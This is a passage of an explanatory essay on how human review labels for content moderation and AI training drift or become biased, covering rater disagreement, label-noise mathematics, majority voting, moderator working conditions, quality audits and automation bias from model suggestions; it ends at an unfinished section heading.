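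That can't explain the scores on "boundaries", or how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of all replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the first psychiatrist reported giving high marks only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied their rule consistently, so asking them to take more care wouldn't have changed their scores.

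The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention disorders. Their ratings differed from their common mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for attention disorders. The gap is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if experts agreed more when the stakes were higher.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found far better agreement among six clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety, and all three gave the same rating 74.7 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, was 0.77. When clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so some of the differences were large.

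These clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, each with its own instructions. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same scoring guide, says that narrower questions helped agreement between clinicians and AI judges reach at least 0.77. Whoever wrote the guide also settled in advance the point that divided the psychiatrists. A chatbot that never mentions being an AI is rated "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm, so a rater only has to check whether the chatbot mentioned it. That decision applies to every rater, and others can read and dispute it.

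Some of the agreement may come from a shared house style, since all six clinicians worked for one company, Spring Health, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. An alpha of 0.77 doesn't show whether they agreed for that reason or because they read the rules correctly.

### A bias the whole team shares

Screen layout can shift everyone's labels in the same direction. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. People who answered both questions on a single screen marked 26.8 percent of the tweets as hate speech. People who labeled all their tweets for hate speech before going back through them for offensive language marked 33.5 percent. The tweets and definitions were the same, and because people were assigned at random, differences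 between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each layout, and the sets made somewhat different predictions about the same new tweets. The models were small and are now old, but any model that fits its labels closely would pick up such a difference.

A company that redesigned its review screen between two rounds of labelling could accidentally shift the boundary its model learns. Comparing reviewers with one another wouldn't reveal the shift, because they would all be using the new screen. Time pressure or a model's suggestion can also push a whole team's labels in one direction.

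### How uneven errors move the line

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the labels a stated standard would give. A short calculation gives its effect on the line.

Let *p(x)* be the true chance that a case with recorded features *x* is a violation. Let *a* be the false-allow rate, the share of violations that reviewers allow, and let *b* be the false-restrict rate, the share of acceptable cases that they restrict. A "restrict" label arises either from a violation that the reviewer caught or from an acceptable case that she restricted by mistake. The recorded chance of "restrict" is therefore

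$\tilde{p}(x) = (1-a)\,p(x) + b\,(1-p(x)) = (1-a-b)\,p(x) + b$

*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) also notes that this relation is a straight line. A model trained on the labels learns the recorded chance and restricts a case when it passes 50 percent. Setting the expression to one half and solving gives the true chance at which the model starts to restrict:

$p^* = \dfrac{1/2 - b}{1 - a - b}$

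If the two error rates are equal and below one half, *p\** is exactly 0.5 whatever their size. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same result. If reviewers misjudge 30 percent of violations and 30 percent of acceptable cases, the line stays where it was, but the company needs many more labels to locate it.

If reviewers miss 30 percent of violations (*a* = 0.3) and wrongly restrict 10 percent of acceptable cases (*b* = 0.1), then *p\** = 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Out of 100 similar requests, 60 of which are violations, reviewers restrict 42 of the violations and 4 of the 40 acceptable requests, which makes 46 "restrict" labels. The model learns to allow such requests, even though most of them break the rule.

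In the padlock example, suppose the curve with its line at 60 and *w* at 4 gives the true chance of a violation. That chance reaches 0.67 at a severity of about 62.8, so a model flexible enough to learn the recorded chances would restrict requests from 62.8 upwards instead of from 60. It would treat requests that score 30 or 90 the same as before. If reviewers missed more than half of all violations, the recorded chance would never reach 50 percent and the model would restrict nothing.

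In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied this kind of noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the right answer. They showed that engineers can compensate by adjusting training. On artificial data, the paper's adjusted methods reached over 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels corrupted. For the reviewers above, the remedy is to restrict a case whenever the recorded chance exceeds 40 percent, because a true chance of 50 percent produces a recorded chance of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

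A company needs to know *a* and *b* to choose the 40 percent figure. If it has only the labels, it can't tell whether a recorded chance of 40 percent comes from careful reviewers and a true chance of 40 percent, or from lenient reviewers and a true chance of 50 percent. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most such problems the labels alone do not determine the correct rule.

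The damage is also easy to miss in testing. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting detector signals, points out that a model can learn to rank cases correctly directly from labels with this kind of noise, and that the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. A test of whether the model gives worse requests higher scores would therefore miss a shift in the threshold.

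### Errors that depend on the case

Reviewers make more mistakes on borderline cases, and more on some subjects than on others. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), these mistakes don't change which rule is best as long as, for every kind of case, the label reviewers give most often is still the one most likely to be right.

A sympathetic story can break that condition. In a hypothetical group of requests, half include such a story, and 70 percent of each half are violations. Reviewers miss 60 percent of the violations with a story and 10 percent of those without one, and they never restrict an acceptable request. They therefore label 28 percent of the requests with a story "restrict" and 63 percent of those without one. The model learns to answer requests with a story and refuse those without one, although both are equally likely to be violations. Collecting more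 labels in the same way would only make the model more confident in this distinction.

The earlier remedy doesn't help either. Adjusting for the average miss rate of 35 percent would lower the cut-off from 50 to 32.5 percent, but the requests with a story would still fall below it. The trained policy now makes an exception for people with a good story, although nobody wrote that exception into the rule.

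*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) finds that labeling errors spread evenly over all cases do little harm to a model until they reach a tipping point. That point is very high when the model chooses among 1,000 categories, but it is 50 percent when the only choices are "allow" and "restrict". An overall error rate of 10 percent can therefore seem safe even when more than half the labels for one kind of request are wrong.

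### Majority votes

The usual answer to unreliable labels is to collect several per case and take the majority. If three reviewers are each right 75 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$

With five reviewers the figure is 90 percent. The table applies the same calculation to the error rates used above.

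| Reviewers voting | Right answers, if each is right 75% of the time | Violations missed, if each misses 30% | Violations missed, if each misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 84% | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 90% | 16% | 68% |

Voting reduces the shift in the line but doesn't remove it. For reviewers who miss 30 percent of violations and wrongly restrict 10 percent of acceptable cases, *p\** falls from 0.67 with one reviewer to 0.62 with three and 0.59 with five. Voting makes things worse in the last column, where most reviewers are misled by the sympathetic story and outvote the minority who aren't.

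All these figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that all reviewers misread the guidelines in the same way on a tenth of the cases, and that on the rest each reviewer is independently right five times in six. Each is still right 75 percent of the time, so their individual records look the same as before. But a majority vote of five is right 87 percent of the time instead of 90, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 90.

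### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

A vote gives every reviewer equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate how reliable each person is even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, but the method can also be applied to a review queue.

1. Give every case a provisional answer, usually from the majority vote.
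2. Treat those answers as true, and work out each reviewer's own false-allow and false-restrict rates, together with the overall share of violations.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is a violation, given who said what about it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, describes steps 2 and 3 as the two halves of the algorithm. In step 3, one reliable reviewer can outweigh two unreliable ones. Suppose half of all cases are violations, Anna is wrong 10 percent of the time, and Ben and Carl are each wrong 40 percent of the time. Anna restricts a case and the other two allow it. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the case is a violation and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is acceptable. Since violations and acceptable cases are equally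 common, the probability that this case is a violation is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80 percent.

Formally, the procedure looks for the error rates $\theta_j$ of each reviewer *j* that make the recorded labels $y_{ij}$ most probable:

$\max_{\theta} \sum_i \log \sum_{z} p(z) \prod_j p(y_{ij} \mid z, \theta_j)$

Here *z* is the unknown right answer to case *i*. Taking the product assumes that reviewers err independently given that answer, and using a single *z* assumes that there is only one right answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), who survey more than 110 works on annotator disagreement in *Beyond Consensus*, observe that such a model attributes all disagreement to unreliable annotators and none to ambiguous cases.

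The method can correct for one lenient reviewer on a balanced team. But suppose nine reviewers out of ten read "mainly" too loosely and the tenth reads it as the policy writer meant it. The method's provisional answers follow the nine, so it rates the tenth as too restrictive and gives her labels less weight. It then assigns the shared mistake a higher confidence than a simple vote would.

### Disagreement as information

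The calculations so far treat one answer as right and the others as noise. Many researchers, including Jafari and colleagues, now object that people apply different standards to contested questions, and that merging their labels hides a choice about whose standard to use. An average of the strict and the lenient psychiatrist matches neither one's idea of good care, and nobody chose it as a policy.

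In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) tested how such a choice affects different groups of users, using ratings by 16,221 Americans of some 102,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women wanted a given comment removed slightly more often than men did (33 versus 30 percent), and Asian respondents more often than Black, Hispanic or white respondents. Women and Asian respondents rated the comments about as toxic as others did, but they favored removal at a lower level of toxicity.

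Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these respondents and calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group the team would remove. As the share of men on the team rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share removed for women fell from 22.5 to 12 percent. When one moderator decided each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were less protected than others until people like them made up about 40 percent of the team. That threshold rose to roughly 70 percent when a majority of five decided, because voting favours whichever standard is already more common, as it did with the sympathetic story.

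The respondents weren't professional moderators and had no platform's rules to follow, and the dataset contains more disputed comments than an ordinary feed. The voting results also rely on a model's predictions of how people would have judged comments they never saw. Guidelines and training would probably narrow the differences, so the percentages aren't a reliable estimate for a company's review team. Even on such a team, though, the mix of reviewers can determine which comments are judged acceptable.

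A change of staff can therefore cause drift even if no reviewer changes her mind. Suppose some reviewers restrict everything above 55 and the rest restrict everything above 65. Between those scores, the label depends on which reviewer gets the case. If the strict reviewers handle 55 percent of cases, most labels in that band are "restrict", and a flexible model puts the line at 55. If a few of them leave and their share falls to 45 percent, the line jumps to 65. The smooth curve from the padlock example would move much less, from about 59.5 to 60.5 if cases are evenly spread, because it has to fit the whole range. In both cases the rule becomes more permissive.

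The self-agreement studies allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose one person calls a text hateful with probability *p* and another with probability *q*. They disagree with each other with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If each sees the text twice, the average probability that a person contradicts her own first answer is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). The first expression exceeds the second by (*p* − *q*)². People with identical tendencies would therefore disagree with each other as often as with themselves, and only disagreement above that rate comes from lasting differences.

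In the bilingual hate speech experiment, pairs of annotators disagreed 35.8 percent of the time and individuals contradicted themselves 25.5 percent of the time. People's own inconsistency could therefore account for about seven-tenths of the disagreement, and for closer to eight-tenths in the four-task experiment. Both samples were small, and people may really have changed their minds in two weeks, but the results are evidence against reading every split vote as a clash of values. Inconsistency does not explain the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries, where one of them gave the same mark to 92 percent of replies.

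Abercrombie and colleagues found that the texts on which individuals changed their answers tended to be the ones the group disagreed on (a correlation of 0.62), so when a reviewer changes a label, that is a fair sign that the case is borderline.

It is much harder to identify the kind of disagreement in a single case. The 2025 paper proposed that a case is subjective if people disagree but each sticks to her answer, and ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. Two researchers then sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They barely agreed with each other on some tasks, and their categories did not match the measured pattern.

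Engineers can avoid merging the labels. In the newer methods that Xu and Jurgens describe, a model predicts what each annotator would say about a case, instead of a single right answer. Some models have a separate output for every annotator. Others place annotators who judge alike close together on a kind of map, so the model can learn about someone from only a few labels. In one such method, jury learning, the company specifies the make-up of a panel and the model predicts its votes. Specifying the panel puts the mix of standards in writing, and the mix stays the same when the staff changes.

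The method needs a record of who gave each label, more labels per case and more computing power. Companies using it are also tempted to treat a demographic group as if it had one opinion. Xu and Jurgens warn that group identity does not reliably predict how an individual will label, and that predictions for groups with little data may amount to stereotypes. They add that studies have produced conflicting results on whether adding demographic information improves the models.

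## How working conditions and quality scores steer decisions

Two reviewers who hold the same view of the padlock request may label it differently if one has five minutes and the other has fifteen seconds. Employers decide how much time reviewers get, how many clicks each answer takes and what happens to reviewers whose accuracy scores fall. Nobody makes these decisions to change the policy, but they affect the labels that engineers later train on.

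Most of the evidence comes from interviews with content moderators, which can establish that a pressure exists and how people cope with it, but not how many labels it changes.

### Choosing the quicker answer

For *To let content be or not be* (New Media & Society, 2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India. According to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland press article about the research, these moderators routinely got around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. They had to get at least 95 percent right, despite vague training and policies that kept changing. At that volume, a moderator who just meets the target makes about 75 wrong decisions a day.

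*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on interviews to argue that moderators put efficiency ahead of the appropriate decision. A 28-year-old who moderated audio for an Indian platform said she would never recommend de-ranking, which makes content less visible without removing it, because it took too long. When she shared her screen, the researchers counted four steps for de-ranking and two for removing a post or ending a live stream. She skipped whatever the system had flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators tended to remove such content instead because that was quicker. Time pressure can therefore make enforcement more permissive or stricter, depending on the software.

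Suppose the written policy calls for de-ranking 200 posts in a queue, but hurried moderators skip 100 of them, remove 60 and de-rank 40. Skipped posts get no label, so 60 of the 100 labels are "remove". A model trained on those labels will learn to remove posts of this kind, even though the moderators removed fewer than a third of them.

Reviewers of an AI assistant would be similarly tempted to avoid "answer in part" if it required a written explanation while "allow" and "refuse" took one click each. A company could check this fairly easily by comparing how often reviewers choose each option before and after changing the screen.

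The researchers also argue that moderators decide without context. Software highlights suspect words and often separates a post from the conversation around it. One moderator had instructions to remove every highlighted word from a profile, and the researchers watched her do so without considering what the words meant there. Her labels mostly repeat the software's output, so engineers learn very little from them about where the software is wrong.

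They also argue that insecure work makes thorough judgement impossible. One group of freelancers received a message saying that those who couldn't meet the targets "may leave". Over time, moderators reduce long guidelines to a short list of dos and don'ts, made up of violations that are easy to remember and hard to dispute. According to the journal article, they also rely on familiar patterns, their own perceptions and what colleagues know, and carry what they learn into later decisions. The article calls the results "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning that a moderator looks for a reasonable answer without checking that it fits earlier ones. Moderators probably drop a policy's exceptions and qualifications first, and borderline cases often depend on them.

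Sixteen people in one country are a small sample, but workers elsewhere describe similar targets. For *Unveiling* (2026), Gebrekidan interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers in London, with support from a tech workers' union. *Engineered precarities* (2026), by the German development agency GIZ and the Aapti Institute, draws on expert interviews and group consultations about Africa and Asia. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* summarises a labour report with testimony from several countries. An older report from New York University's Stern business school, Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), quotes five former Facebook moderators by name.

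| Source | Interviews | Place | Reported pace | Reported accuracy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and colleagues | 16 moderators | India | 15 to 20 seconds per item | at least 95% |
| Gebrekidan | 11 TikTok workers | London | 172 videos an hour, or 21 seconds each | above 90% |
| GIZ | more than 35 experts, plus three consultations | Sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia | 50 seconds per task | no mistakes at all |
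| Altiorem | workers' reports | Colombia and Kenya | 7 to 12 seconds per case | – |
| Barrett | five named former moderators | Dublin and Tampa | 30 to 60 seconds per item | 98% |

Some of these figures are weaker than they look. Each of GIZ's two figures comes from a single participant. Altiorem also gives 700 to 1,000 cases per shift, but even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take less than three and a half hours, so the rest of the shift is unexplained. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed.

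Workplaces also differ in what reviewers can do with hard cases. The Indian moderators took the quick items first and left complex ones pending, which repeats the selection effect inside the queue. One of GIZ's interviewees described a workplace where moderators could not skip anything. Moderators there do label the hard cases, but in a hurry.

### How an audit produces a score

Employers check accuracy by having someone decide a case again. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association, describes the general method, and the interviews describe what happens to the people whose work is checked.

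1. The company draws a sample of past decisions, often with extra cases from areas that worry it.
2. A colleague or a member of a dedicated quality team decides each case again.
3. Where the two decisions differ, the auditor records an error. At Facebook's contractors, a reviewer who removed the right post but picked the wrong reason from a long menu also lost the point.
4. The share of matching decisions becomes the reviewer's accuracy score.
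5. The reviewer may dispute an error, and the score goes up if the auditor gives way.

Gebrekidan's interviewees explain why moderators care so much about their quality scores. At TikTok, a lower score meant lower pay, and a colleague who did 0.2 percent better might get the bonus instead. Anyone who scored below 90 percent at least three times in a row went on a "performance improvement plan", which one former moderator saw as a way to get rid of people. Altiorem reports that bonuses can make up to 70 percent of a moderator's income and that employers withhold them as discipline. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a companion report, adds that many data workers have short-term contracts or even smaller "micro-contracts", and that software tracks their errors in real time.

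Moderators at Facebook's contractors called the dispute stage "getting your points back". Christopher Gray, who worked in Dublin, once deleted a picture that he believed showed a baby who had died violently. The auditor didn't think there was enough evidence that the baby was dead. After a long argument, the deletion was counted as an error and the picture went back up. Gray and another Dublin moderator recall losing their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s.

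In Tampa, Clifford Jeudy estimated that he got about two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, a reviewer with 6 errors in 100 decisions would start at 94 percent and finish at 98, Facebook's target, without deciding any case differently. Jeudy's figure is one man's recollection. Of Barrett's five moderators, two were suing over their work and two more were considering it, so those four had reason to describe the process at its worst. But if auditors did reverse themselves that often, either many of their first judgements were wrong or they were giving in to people who argued well, and the reviewer's final score would be 98 percent in both cases.

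A single score also doesn't show whether a reviewer's errors are too strict or too lenient. TSPA's guide separates errors into wrongful actions, missed violations, wrong choices of action or policy, and technical faults. A reviewer whose 5 errors in 100 are all wrongful removals and one whose 5 errors are all missed violations both score 95 percent, even though training on their labels shifts the system's standard in opposite directions.

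### Predicting the auditor

Let *r* be the probability that the auditor will restrict a case. A reviewer who restricts it earns the point with probability *r*, and one who allows it earns the point with probability 1 − *r*. The best strategy is therefore to restrict whenever

$r > 1/2$

The written policy affects a reviewer's score only through what the auditor does, so a reviewer who is sure the auditor misreads a rule still scores better by applying the same misreading.

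Trying to predict the auditor's decision needn't cause trouble. If the auditor applies the rule as its writers meant it, a reviewer who predicts that decision correctly is also following the rule, which is the purpose of auditing.

Suppose instead that the auditors now read the rule on break-ins loosely and restrict only cases that score above 63, while the reviewers still restrict those above 60, as the guidelines intend. Of 1,000 audited cases, 60 score between 60 and 63. The reviewers lose a point on each of these, so their average quality score is 94 percent. After some months of losing points, they adopt the auditors' threshold, and their quality score rises to 100 percent. If another 240 cases score above 63, kappa between reviewers and auditors rises from 0.85 to 1. Meanwhile, the reviewers' accuracy under the written policy falls from 100 percent to 94, but a manager who sees only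 the audit results will conclude that the team has improved.

Disputes are unlikely to correct this, because they arise only when the reviewer and the auditor disagree. When both misjudge a case the same way, the auditor marks the decision correct and nobody looks at it again. Auditors often share the reviewers' habits. One of Gebrekidan's interviewees started as a TikTok moderator and later became a quality analyst, and at Facebook's Dublin contractor the auditors worked for the contractor. A contractor whose client expects a quality score of 98 percent has some reason to prefer auditors and reviewers who agree.

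Very high targets add to the pressure. Suppose an auditor who hasn't seen the reviewer's label would match it on 99 percent of clear cases and 75 percent of near-line ones, which is about how often people in the relabelling experiments matched their own earlier answers. If a share *x* of the sample is near the line, the expected score is

$0.99 - 0.24x$

The score reaches 95 percent only if no more than about 17 percent of the sample is borderline, and 98 percent only if no more than about 4 percent is. Many review queues exist to collect uncertain cases, so reviewers who judge independently can't reliably meet such a target. To meet it, they have to learn the auditor's habits, win disputes or hope that the auditor defers to them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that moderators got more than one case in ten wrong, which suggests that 98 percent never realistically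 described independent judgement.

Yang, Smart and Theron, who worked at Google, point out in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) that auditors' own judgements also need checking. They demonstrated their methods on synthetic data in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. Overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.475, but on one question it was only 0.094, barely better than chance. Because the data are synthetic, the figures don't measure how real reviewers behave, but they illustrate how a moderate overall kappa can hide one question that reviewers interpret in completely different ways, perhaps because of its wording.

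Yang and colleagues also consider audits in which the second reviewer can see the first one's answer. In a blind audit, the second reviewer sees neither an earlier decision nor a model's suggestion. A company can compare the two methods by randomly assigning auditors to one or the other. If it can't run an experiment, they suggest comparing changes over time at two sites. Suppose one site starts showing auditors the original labels and its match rate rises from 88 to 95 percent, while a site that keeps audits blind goes from 88 to 90. The estimated effect of showing the labels is the difference between the two rises, 5 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the match rates at both sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

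TSPA also describes slipping cases with known answers into the ordinary queue as a check. Those answers stay fixed even if an auditor's standard has moved. According to the guide, old cases may not resemble what reviewers now see, and the method works only if reviewers can't tell the test cases from ordinary work.

The same audit design exists in AI development. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), a paper on OpenAI's moderation classifier, describes scoring outside annotators against internal auditors' labels, which served as "ground truth". The team also held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous cases and disagreements between annotators and auditors. One aim was to bring the annotators' labels closer to the researchers', so the sessions could either correct a misreading or spread one. They can also settle how to treat a borderline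 case without anyone adding to the written policy.

### New rules, new staff and distant offices

Reviewers have to keep up with rules that change often. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals in 2023 and 2024. Most were managers or directors, and 35 lived in North America. They described rule-writing as never-ending because companies, technology and forms of abuse keep changing. One cited new slurs, which require updates to both the rules and the models. A rule also has to be broad enough to cover many situations and specific enough for a large workforce or an automated system to apply.

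An update that a manager considers necessary may seem to a reviewer like yet another change in what is expected. One of the TikTok workers complained that the goalposts shifted every quarter. TSPA lists rapidly changing policy among the likely causes of widespread errors and gives the example of an office that didn't receive a training update correctly. If auditors learn of a change first, reviewers may discover it by losing points, and they then learn the auditors' interpretation of the new rule.

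Suppose a company lowers its threshold from 60 to 55 and half the reviewers take a month to notice. Cases that score between the two will get a mixture of labels, and a model trained on that month's work may end up with a threshold in between. This is lag at first, but it becomes drift if reviewers never update their private lists of dos and don'ts.

Turnover weakens the team's memory of what a rule originally meant. Barrett found anecdotal evidence that Facebook moderators rarely stayed more than a year or two. A Facebook vice president described the rate of departures as low, but the company wouldn't disclose it. If half a team leaves each year, one in eight of the original members remains after three years. Gray described eight days of training with slides, and one TikTok moderator had two weeks, so newcomers presumably learn many of the finer distinctions from colleagues and from their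 audit results. They can pick up the team's small misunderstandings the same way.

Outsourcing further separates reviewers from the people who write the rules. Valera Zaicev moderated Russian-language material for Facebook in Dublin as a contractor's employee. At first he worked in Facebook's own building, handled 60 to 80 items a day and could ask Facebook's regional experts for help. After he moved to the contractor's building, his target rose to 350 items a day, which cut the time for each from at least six minutes to less than a minute and a half. He recalled that his new supervisors didn't know the region's slurs or political tensions. He thought this pressure typically led moderators to leave up material that perhaps should have come down.

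A manager in India described a similar distance in Shulruff and Menking's study. Few senior leaders worked there, decisions were made elsewhere, and even people who worked late overlapped with colleagues in the United States for only three or four hours a day. A reviewer who asks what "mainly" means may not get an answer until the day after her quota is due.

Facebook justified outsourcing by saying that contractors could hire speakers of dozens of languages, cover nearly every time zone and move people quickly to a crisis. Those are real advantages for accuracy, and a local contractor may understand a post better than headquarters does. But at TikTok in London, outsourcing moved one moderator whom Gebrekidan interviewed away from his own language. He began on content in that language, switched to live video when contractors took over that work, and ended up moderating live video in English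 after the company outsourced live video in his language too.

### Fewer reviewers at Meta and TikTok

Both companies are now reducing the number of people who make these decisions. Meta plans to move more than 90 percent of review work on some content to AI by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The target is a share of review work, although the title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies it to staff. Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some of the "skeleton teams" had lost as much as two-thirds of their people.

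According to Dupré, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. One employee tried to contact some teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed. Meta replied that the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, though this figure is an average. It added that users can appeal.

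Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 50 wrongful removals and miss 50 violations, while an AI system reviewing the same cases makes 70 wrongful removals and misses 17 violations. The system makes 13 percent fewer mistakes but is much stricter. Average accuracy across languages could likewise improve while accuracy in smaller languages falls. Meta's statement doesn't break the mistakes down by type or language.

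TikTok automated earlier, and in the second quarter of 2026 it removed more than 188 million videos, over 97 percent of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Other routes accounted for roughly 5 million removals, a figure that excludes videos people reviewed and kept. In August 2025 the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and by November more than 400 people had lost their jobs. Gebrekidan argues that the company was moving much of the work to cheaper contractors abroad, so the number of human labels has probably fallen less than the number of London staff.

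The number of labels matters less than how independent they are. If *n* reviewers judge the same case and any two of them have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is about as informative as that of

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$

fully independent reviewers. With no correlation, cutting a team from 100 people to 10 loses 90 percent of its independent judgement. With a correlation of 0.1, the original 100 people are worth only about 9 independent reviewers, and the remaining 10 are worth about 5. Years of shared training and audits may therefore have used up much of a team's independence before any layoffs. But the remaining reviewers' individual leanings also count for more, because fewer colleagues balance them out.

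A language model that takes over the labelling can produce millions of labels cheaply, but if it misreads a rule, it will probably repeat the mistake in every similar case. Asking the same model again adds little because its errors are highly correlated, and a second model trained on the same labels may share them. A company needs people to judge some of the same cases without seeing the model's answer to find such mistakes. These reviewers need enough time to disagree with the model and a score that doesn't penalize them for it.

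## How a model's suggestion pulls the reviewer's decision

Suppose the reviewer sees the padlock request with a suggested answer, "restrict", beside the user's message. She would have allowed the request without the suggestion, but she clicks "restrict", and her label enters the training data as a human judgement.

The suggestion may have led her to notice the signs of a burglar in the message and overlook the signs of a tenant. This is anchoring, in which a suggestion seen first influences a later judgement. She may instead have accepted the answer to avoid the work of checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Or she may know that the model is usually right about locks and that she often isn't, in which case following it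 was sensible.

How far a sensible reviewer should move depends on the model's record. Let *q* be the probability of a violation in her view before she sees the suggestion. Let *h* be the share of violations for which the model suggests "restrict", and *f* the share of acceptable requests for which it suggests the same. Her probability after seeing "restrict", *q′*, should satisfy

$\dfrac{q'}{1-q'} = \dfrac{q}{1-q} \times \dfrac{h}{f}$

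If she starts at 40 percent and the model is right nine times in ten on both kinds of request, she should end at 86 percent and restrict. If the model is right only six times in ten, she should end at 50 percent, undecided. The formula assumes the model's mistakes are unrelated to hers. If a misleading phrase leads both to the same mistake, the suggestion is weaker evidence.

When a model suggests "restrict" and the reviewer agrees, her label is the same whether she checked the suggestion or copied it. A company whose reviewers agree with the model 90 percent of the time therefore can't tell from that figure how often they check its answers.

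### Planted errors and recorded first answers

Researchers can show some people suggestions they know to be wrong and show others no suggestion. If the people who saw the wrong suggestions do worse on those cases, the suggestions did harm. Researchers can also record each person's decision before the suggestion appears. The suggestion can't anchor that first answer, so a later switch reflects trust in the advice or second thoughts.

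In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to give a first answer on whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues counted a switch to the algorithm's wrong answer as automation bias and a refusal of its right answer as "algorithm aversion".

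In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm 9 percent of the time. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. But cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the fact that cadets changed their answers less often doesn't prove that they judged the algorithm better.

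Their response to its record is better evidence. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. The public's figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so familiarity with AI may explain some of the difference.)

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine task. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, and planted four errors in the seven tables that counted towards the results. People caught 82 percent of spelling-type errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that they couldn't recognise without applying the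 rules for what counts as an emission. Cases near a rule's boundary resemble that last group, because a wrong suggestion looks normal until the reviewer works through the rule.

Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell how many of those errors they would have made without them. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which made them reject fewer figures than the other half, much as the Indian moderators avoided the option that took four clicks. The effect was small, and it didn't lower overall accuracy, because these participants also rejected fewer correct figures.

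People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row. A company therefore can't assume that a few bad suggestions or a bonus for accuracy will make its reviewers suspicious.

### Five annotators and GPT-4's labels

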